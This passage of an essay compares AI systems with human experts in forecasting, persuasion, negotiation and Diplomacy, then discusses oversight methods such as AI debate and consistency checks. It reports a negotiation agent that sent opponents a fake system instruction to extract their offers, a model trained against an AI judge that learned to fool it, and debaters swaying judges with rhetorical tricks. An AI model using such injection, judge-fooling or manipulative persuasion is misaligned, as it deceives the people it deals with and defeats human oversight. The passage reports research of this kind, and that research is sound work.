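The bots' record also depends on the type of question. In spring they did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers, by an average of 3.47 points, and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These samples are small, and Metaculus found a way for bots to gain on numerical questions without being more accurate. If the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers. Humans couldn't easily do the same because they drew their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus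 converted such questions to a different format when it found them.

### Professionals one at a time

The professionals look stronger as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot. By summer that number had fallen to four, although professionals still took six of the top ten places.

One reason is that the professionals could read and discuss each other's forecasts, whereas the bots' forecasts stayed hidden, so each professional's forecast could include some of what the others knew. This probably helped the professionals in the individual ranking and left them less to gain from averaging their forecasts as a team. The bots gained more from averaging. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten bots.

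Adding more bots doesn't keep helping, because the extra ones are worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The individual ranking adds up points, so it also depends on how many questions each entrant answered. In spring a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average among the top 20 but ranked 15th, because it had answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Ranking by average would make it easier for a bot to place high by luck after answering only a few questions.

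In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The projection covered language models using its standard prompt, but the bots on the tournament team are more elaborate. The best bot using that prompt ranked 18th in spring, so a close result for the team doesn't mean that an ordinary language model has caught up with the professionals.

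### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, a bot won the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AI systems. Other bots came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the spring Cup, humans had taken the top two places and an AI had come third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

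The Cup has only about 50 questions. Over that many, even Ben, who exaggerates by 20 points every time, would beat or tie Ana 8 percent of the time, and the best entrants in the Cup are much closer in ability than Ana and Ben. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. The order changed even in the last two weeks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August with bots in first, fourth and fifth place. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, but he still describes such results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

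The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best, and they shared only $5,000 in prizes. Many answered few questions, which made it easier for a bot to rank high in the full field. In the spring Cup, a standard Metaculus bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, in the top 3 percent. Everyone who beat it was among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it also ranked 33rd in that group, in the lower half (Metaculus, 2026).

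The Cup rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for as long as possible. A bot can answer as soon as a question opens and then check the news all day. De Neufville writes that Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. FutureEval scores only the forecasts that stand when a question closes, so answering early does not improve a forecaster's score there.

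Entrants may also be able to learn from the crowd. On its main site, Metaculus reveals the combined forecast of all participants after a question has been open for a while. This crowd forecast has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016, so copying it is a good strategy. The bots in FutureEval could not see the professionals' forecasts, so that contest is a better test of whether a bot can forecast independently.

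### Superforecasters who were not there

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

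ForecastBench uses two kinds of questions. It generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and it takes market questions from platforms where people bet on or forecast events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above them on market questions.

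The test of equal accuracy gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is evidence of a difference, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The superforecasters had made no forecasts for the test since 2024. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute compares the two groups by adjusting each score for question difficulty. As with two rating pools joined by only a few games, a small error in the adjustment would shift every comparison between the groups.

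Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, has criticised the comparison. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are easy to check. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters saw them without warning. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get multiple attempts, so the best attempt may just be lucky, as with private testing in the language-model arena.

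Another objection is that an AI system may be copying the market. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. A market price combines the opinions of many people, so a system that repeats it can score well without any skill of its own. *Not So Fast* also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database.

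Betting can answer the copying objection, because a system that only repeats the market price gives no grounds for betting against it. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio since June by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the history of the market Kalshi, but a result picked from the top of a long list of traders is likely to reflect a lot of luck.

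The three verdicts are easier to reconcile when the conditions stand side by side.

| | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Ten selected professionals | Anyone who entered | Superforecasters, last asked in 2024 |
| What it compares | Two teams, and also individuals | Individuals | AI systems with the superforecasters' median forecast |
| Questions | The same for both sides, 99 in spring | The same for both sides, about 50, but many entrants skipped some | Different for the two sides |
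| Could an AI copy the other forecasters? | No | Possibly, once the site revealed the crowd's forecast | Possibly, on market questions |
| Latest result | Professionals 0.26 points ahead, no clear difference | AI first, second and fifth | No clear difference |

FutureEval is the strongest of these tests, because selected professionals and bots answered the same questions at about the same time. It supports the claim that the best AI forecasters, working as a team, are close to a team of very good humans. None of the three tests establishes that AI is superhuman at forecasting in the strict sense. A median forecast is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts behind it, so a system that matched the superforecasters' median would probably beat most individual superforecasters. But in that comparison, the system and the superforecasters answered different questions.

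### Questions that nobody can settle in time

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) concludes from ForecastBench and the Cup that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. FutureEval is better evidence that AI equals top humans than that it beats them. The essay makes more cautious claims about other questions that people want answered.

A forecasting contest can include only precisely worded questions that a later event will settle. Even then, organisers can't always tell what the answer was. In spring Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the bots' 327 questions.

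The Cup also covers only about four months, while governments and companies often need forecasts for years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage over such periods. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. If an AI system entered a five-year contest, its developers would probably replace it before the contest ended.

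Other questions depend on a condition, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. If they lose, the forecast can never be scored. If they win and the market crashes, the forecast can be scored, but a government deciding what to do would want to know whether the election caused the crash, and for that it would need to see what would have happened if the Democrats had lost.

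About a year before the essay appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to *Astral Codex Ten* thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions and were working on a new test to measure the gap.

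## Persuasion, negotiation and games played in words

Some conversations end in a result that anyone can check, such as a donation, a price or a won game. The speakers can argue however they like, and the result shows who did better without anyone having to rate their arguments.

The largest contest of this kind put AI systems against expert human persuaders in live text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, supported the work. The researchers preregistered all four experiments. They published their plans before collecting any data, so they could not pick a favourable measure afterwards.

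### Measuring a changed mind

In three of the experiments, each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI system, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions.

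The persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the persuader's listeners and those who had the neutral chat, adjusted for their starting opinions. If both groups start at 40, and the persuader's listeners finish at 53 while the others finish at 41, the effect is 12 points. The neutral chat matters because people may answer slightly differently the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

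Unlike opponents in Go, the AI and the human persuader never face each other. Comparing their average results is still fair because participants were randomly assigned to persuaders.

### Champions, canvassers and crowd workers

The human persuaders came from four groups. The table gives each group's effect in points, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Hourly pay | Effect | AI's lead |
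|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice, 4 days' notice | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice, 21 days' notice | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved listeners by about 13 points. Their lead over each human group has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so luck can't explain any of these leads. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

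The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, which every other group had to use. The best persuader in each group except the random workers won £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's. This bonus averaged about £8.50 for the debaters.

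The experiment measured success at changing people's minds. Judges award debating titles for the quality of the arguments, so these titles are a slightly odd qualification for this contest. The tournament winners had qualified by changing people's minds, but they did no better than the debaters.

To be superhuman in the strict sense, the AI systems must beat the best individual as well as the group averages. The AI average in the first two experiments was 13.9 points, and the highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9. But each debater held only about 18 conversations, far too few to measure one person accurately, so the method pulls every estimate towards the group's average, which makes an outstanding individual hard to spot.

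Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without this pull on the estimates. Three estimates were then above the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant, compared with about 16 expected if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI. Probably few of these people could match the AI, but one exceptional persuader could still be among them. Checking whether a particular person is that good would probably take a few hundred of their conversations.

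### The same speed and the same length

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their effect on listeners rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from luck. Compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before the coaching and 4.1 points behind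 after it.

The restricted AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each message and keep to the debaters' average length. Models don't follow length instructions exactly, so the researchers set a new target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half, its target for the second half is 42.

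With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The original contest was arguably unequal, since no human can type 294 words in a second. The platform added to the human persuaders' disadvantage by disabling pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and by preventing them from typing until the listener had replied. A professional with a file of prepared answers might have done better.

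But speed is part of the AI's ability, and anyone who uses it to persuade people gets that speed too. The unrestricted result shows who changes more minds in a 14-minute text chat, while the restricted result measures whether the AI also argues better than an expert who has the same time and space. DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions for a similar reason, but in persuasion people may reasonably want both results.

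The restriction changed both speed and length, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, those that made more claims changed more minds.

This can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters seem to have made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about twelve. The restricted AI also had longer conversations, so it wrote roughly 350 words in each, compared with about 280 for a coached debater, which means the debaters were at least as persuasive per word.

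### Twenty-one pence

The fourth experiment used money because people can change a stated opinion without giving anything up. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

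Compared with listeners who had a neutral chat, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is based on these two figures. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The multiple is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, the AI would have been less than twice as effective.

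Canvassers usually persuade people by speaking to them, so a typed chat may understate their skill. They were also asking for pennies from a bonus that the other person had just received.

### Convincing people and being right

Persuasion experiments avoid the main weakness of expert comparisons, which is that the judge has to know whether an argument is good. Listeners in these experiments only have to say what they think about the policy, so they need no expertise, and the test still works if the persuader knows far more than they do.

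The score measures only influence. A persuader who could talk people into a policy and later out of it would win both contests, although he can't have been right both times. The experiments give no evidence that the AI's advice was better or that its listeners ended up with more accurate opinions.

The listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated web search to check the persuaders' claims. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is a bad sign for any plan to find the truth by having AI systems debate in front of ordinary people, although nobody argued the other side in this study.

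Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. A change of 13 points could come from either. Someone has to read the conversation and check the facts to tell which, so the assessment again depends on a judge.

### Outside the experiment

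In September 2026 the researchers asked the listeners about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on what listeners did with a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

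Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion on paper, but argues that this hasn't carried over to the real world because AI can't make people listen. Participants in the experiments earned about £12 an hour to read the messages and reply, whereas a campaign, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, has to get 14 minutes of a stranger's attention without paying for it.

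The choice of experts is also open to question. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, to include sales, comedy, building relationships and reshaping what a whole public believes. Its examples of peak human ability include Bill Clinton discussing politics in person and Henry Kissinger at diplomacy. World-champion debaters are not obviously as persuasive as these people, and Clinton would have little chance to use his talent in a typed chat with a stranger. The experiments support the narrower claim that AI systems beat every group of experts tested at changing strangers' opinions in a short text chat.

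### Dividing the pie

In a negotiation the other side is also trying to win, whereas a persuader's listener has nothing to lose by agreeing. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which 13 language models bargained with each other over exercises from business-school courses. GPT-5 also bargained with MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course.

The score depends on what each side would get without a deal. Suppose a seller has another offer of £400,000 for her building, and the buyer could get an equally good building elsewhere for £500,000. They agree on £460,000. The deal leaves the seller £60,000 better off and the buyer £40,000 better off, so the total gain, or "pie", is £100,000 and the seller gets 60 percent. The exercise fixes the value of each side's alternative in advance, so the score follows from the agreed price and nobody has to judge how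 well either side bargained.

A plain Bradley–Terry model would record this deal only as a win for the seller. Zhu and colleagues keep the size of the share:

log odds of A's expected share = skill of A − skill of B + effect of speaking first + effect of A's role

The last two terms are needed because a role can be easier to play, just as White has an advantage in chess.

In 68 sessions of an exercise about the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the value it was dividing with students. But the students were always the sellers, so GPT-5 would have benefited every time if the exercise favoured buyers. In a second exercise, about a job offer, roles were assigned at random, and the students had just had extra coaching on deals with several issues. They took 53.8 percent over 40 sessions, a lead that could be due to chance. These results suggest that GPT-5 was about as good as a trained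 student, and perhaps better at haggling over a single price. Zhu and colleagues cite research that such students do about as well as professionals, but nobody has tested the best negotiators in this way.

A negotiator's share of the deal can also be a misleading score. When a deal covers salary, start date and location, each side can increase the total value by conceding on the issues it cares about least. A negotiator who gets 45 percent of £200,000 has done better for her client than one who gets 60 percent of £100,000, but scores lower. Zhu and colleagues measured total value separately. In another job exercise, pairs of students reached 87 percent of the maximum total value on average, and two copies of GPT-5 reached 96 percent.

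A tournament between AI agents can reward tricks that would be useless against a person. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, and every agent bargained with every other. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports a final total of over 180,000 negotiations. One of the strongest agents used a trick that many human sellers would see through. It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, which told them to list their offers, from the first to the best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden.

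The organisers also let people bargain with the agents. By the time of the 2025 paper, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, but Vaccaro and colleagues wanted at least 100 per agent before trusting a ranking.

People and models may bargain very differently even when they get similar results. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people in one trading game made concessions out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. An opponent who knew this could offer the models less. Models that match opponents who don't know the weakness may therefore do worse against opponents who do, as KataGo did in Go.

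### Diplomacy

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for marked regions of the map called supply centres. Before each move they talk in private and can promise each other anything, but no promise is binding. They then submit written orders, which all take effect at the same moment. A player wins by capturing enough centres, so the position on the board determines the result, even though the players spend most of the game talking.

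Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. These results make it superhuman only in the weaker sense of being better than most players. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Cicero combined a fairly small language model with a planning system and needed extensive training on games between people.

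Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero again in 24 games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, which the researchers took as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally good, Cicero would have been expected to win about 14 games and would have had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Supply-centre counts are better evidence because they compare people and Cicero playing the same power. Cicero averaged more centres with each of the seven powers, though with Italy the lead was only 4.1 to 3.9.

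Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how often players persuaded each other. Players entered their planned orders before a round of conversation and their final orders after it. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient hadn't planned the move but then made it. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded only 10.9 percent of the time, although it won most of its games. The players knew that some opponents were programs and became fairly good at spotting them, so distrust of machines may explain part of the difference.

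To measure the effect of communication, researchers had seven copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. All seven were equally skilled at choosing moves, but only three could send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games provide no evidence that Cicero's messages helped it win, though talk may matter more among people, who can take offence at silence or remember a betrayal.

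Winning a game of *Diplomacy* doesn't prove that a program was better with words, because strong moves can make up for weak persuasion. One version of the game, called Gunboat, has no messages at all. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Meta's Gunboat program found strategies experienced players would usually avoid, such as playing Germany mainly as a naval power. The conversation in the full game is also narrow, mostly about alliances, past and future moves, and what a third player has been saying, so the best player in the world at it might still be unable to explain a contract or comfort a friend.

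## Proposed tests for work with no agreed winner

Most professional work has no final score, and nothing that happens soon afterwards shows how good it was. Suppose a city asks for advice on flood defence. A leading engineer writes a memo recommending a higher river wall, and a language model writes one recommending new wetlands upstream, which would hold back floodwater but cover some farmland. The plans cost the same, and the city can afford only one. Could anything except somebody's opinion show that the model's memo is better?

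The city can meet some of the five conditions for a contest without a judge. It can give both sides the same brief, data and deadline, and it can offer the engineer a large bonus for beating the model. But no rule or event decides the winner. The city also gets only one game, because if it builds the wall, it never finds out how the wetlands would have done. And until someone defines winning, nobody knows whether winning is what the city cares about.

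The city could ask residents to vote. Suppose 1,000 of them read both memos and 640 prefer the model's. Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of 100 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 78 to 123. Like arena ratings for chatbots, this measures preferences precisely, but it doesn't show which plan would keep more homes dry, and more votes wouldn't change that. Flood engineers would be better voters, like the professionals who graded the work in *GDPval*, but if the model's plan relies on something no engineer knows, they may take it for a mistake.

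### Two models argue and a judge decides

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose helping a human judge by having two AI systems debate. Each system answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say researchers must test in each setting.

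"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate with Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best reply, the first copy can answer, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. In this sense, a game of Go is a debate about the first move, and the rules of Go decide who wins.

A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge too long to answer herself. Suppose the model writes in its memo that 40,000 of the million homes in the city are below the level of its worst flood, and an opponent says the figure is wrong. The judge can't visit a million homes, so the model has to split its figure between the northern and southern halves of the city. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The model then splits the figure for that half,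 and the opponent picks again. After 20 rounds only one home is left, and the judge measures its elevation. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in the class NP if she sees one answer with its supporting evidence. If she watches a perfectly played debate of many rounds, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. It includes everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters never miss a flaw and that the judge never gets the last step wrong, so Irving and colleagues treat it only as an analogy for debates with people.

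They also describe two difficulties that would affect the flood memos. One is chance. A debater could defend a forecast by describing a storm hour by hour, with rainfall that is plausible in each hour but extremely unlikely as a whole. The opponent could not point to any single step as false.

The other difficulty is that some options can't be ranked. In their example, a debater argues that holidays in Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and the judge should reward that answer if the debater can defend it. The wall and the wetlands may be just as hard to rank.

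### How well judges do

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers so that they can count the judge's mistakes. In 2018 Irving and colleagues used as the judge a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels, and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it didn't have to, the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of games.

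In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. People chose the right answer 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent when they could question a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88 percent when two AI systems debated. AI judges scored 48, 54 and 76 percent in the same three conditions.

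Khan and colleagues also computed Elo ratings for the debaters from the judges' choices, so these ratings measure persuasiveness. Each debater had a higher rating when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate.

The debaters in this experiment could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. The judges could understand the story but did not have the text. A councillor has the whole flood memo but lacks an engineer's training, which is harder to supply by quotation. Debate does not always help even when the story is hidden. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 percent of the time with human debaters and 74 percent with a single human adviser. With AI systems in those roles, judges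 were right 78 percent of the time with debaters and 80 percent with a single adviser.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is closer to the councillor's situation, as it reports on people with strong beliefs about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 10 percent overall compared with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2 percent for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 percent for sceptics, who were wrong more often.

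Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent after the debate, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. With only two possible answers, 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about one time in 11. The debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but it may not have made them much more accurate than guessing.

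A debater can also win votes without a better case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its argument, adding jargon or using a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary uses of these tricks may have a smaller effect.

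Results with AI judges depend on which model is judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems, and let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. One critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

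*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did about 3 points worse.

Developers can also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and then stayed high. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3 percent. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's objections, which grew longer and longer in early runs and won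 almost every time.

A debate could expose a false figure in either flood memo. It would be less useful if every figure was right and the plans just had different advantages, because the judge would have to choose based on her own preferences. The engineer could debate the model herself, but AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters in text chats, so the model might win with the worse plan.

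### Looking for contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes asking a model related questions whose right answers must obey some rule, even if nobody knows those answers, and checking whether the model's answers obey it. For example, if a model recommends a six-metre flood wall for one flood and a five-metre wall for a bigger one, a reader can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the right height for either.

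The test found inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning. After Black played the move it recommended, Leela's estimate fell to 0. Large errors were rare. Turning or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation of a position without pawns or castling, but it shifted Leela's evaluation by more than a quarter of the full range in 0.09 percent of 200,000 such positions.

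The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves much more often. When GPT-4 estimated the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not, the sum was more than 20 points away from 100 percent in 10.9 percent of cases. In a test of bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail in 78 cases where it would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

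These checks can prove that a model made errors without needing an expert, but they can't show that the model is better than anyone. Leela is superhuman but still fails some of them. A model that told every city to build nothing would pass the wall-height check despite giving terrible advice. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are no errors.

Agreement between experts has the same weakness. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be completely right, but two who agree could have any score. The engineer and the model could both recommend a six-metre wall and both be wrong.

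People contradict themselves too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran consistency checks on human raters as well as AI judges and found both unstable. The city could therefore ask the engineer the same questions and count each side's contradictions. This would produce a clear winner, but it would measure only the advisers' consistency.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that make more consistent forecasts also make more accurate ones, using bets to measure contradictions. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that the city will flood within ten years and a 60 percent chance that it won't. If the model buys bets at those prices, someone can sell it two tickets for 60 pence each, one that pays £1 if the city floods and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. The seller collects £1.20 and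 pays out £1 either way. A larger guaranteed profit means a worse contradiction.

On the researchers' test questions, models that contradicted themselves less also tended to make better forecasts, and for some of the checks the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not make them more accurate. Once developers train a model to be consistent, its consistency score may no longer indicate how accurate it is.

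### Waiting for the flood

Alternatively, one of the plans could be built to see whether the city floods. A flood would show that the plan had failed, without anyone having to judge it. But a flood with a 1 percent chance each year has only a 26 percent chance of happening within 30 years, so a city that stays dry may just have been lucky. The model will probably be obsolete by the time a flood comes.

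A randomised trial across many cities would avoid relying on one river. Suppose a city has a 1 percent chance of a serious flood each year under engineers' plans and a 0.5 percent chance under the model's plans. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to randomly assign plans to roughly 950 cities and follow them for ten years. They would need even more cities if one storm could flood several at once. No council is likely to accept a randomly assigned flood plan.

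Trials are easier when results come quickly. In a randomised donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised more money than professional canvassers. The experiment counted money instead of opinions, and each result took minutes. The choice of measure still mattered, because there would have been no winner if the researchers had counted only gifts made months later.

Without random assignment, the outcome may reflect which cities chose which plan. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, has the same problem. Suppose traders bet on whether the city will flood under each plan, and bets on the unused plan are cancelled. The council will build the wall if a pending river survey shows high flood risk, and the wetlands if it shows low risk.

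| Survey result | Chance of flood with the wall | Chance of flood with the wetlands |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10% | 20% |
| Low risk | 2% | 4% |

The wall halves the risk in both cases. But the city will only build it if the risk is high, so well-informed traders will price a flood at 10 percent with the wall and 4 percent with the wetlands, making the better plan look more than twice as dangerous. If a coin flip decided which plan to build, and both survey results were equally likely, traders would price a flood at 6 percent with the wall and 12 percent with the wetlands, and the wall would correctly look safer.

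Business results can be measured sooner than the outcomes of floods, but they record buyers' opinions, as votes do. If councils paid more for the model's memos than for engineers' memos, they would be backing their preference with money instead of just stating it in a survey. They would still be buying before the flood, when they can't yet tell whether the advice is good, so high sales would show only that they expected good advice.

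A prediction can also influence the outcome that would have tested it, as Fluri and colleagues mention. If the memo warns that a district will flood and the city raises the ground in response, the flood may never come, and the warning will then look mistaken because people acted on it.

Someone must also decide what counts as damage. A wall may keep the city dry by sending more water to the next town, so the plan that best protects the city could cause more damage along the river as a whole. Counting damage in pounds gives an expensive house more weight than a cheap one. These choices can change which plan wins, even if every measurement is perfect.

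### Scoring the parts

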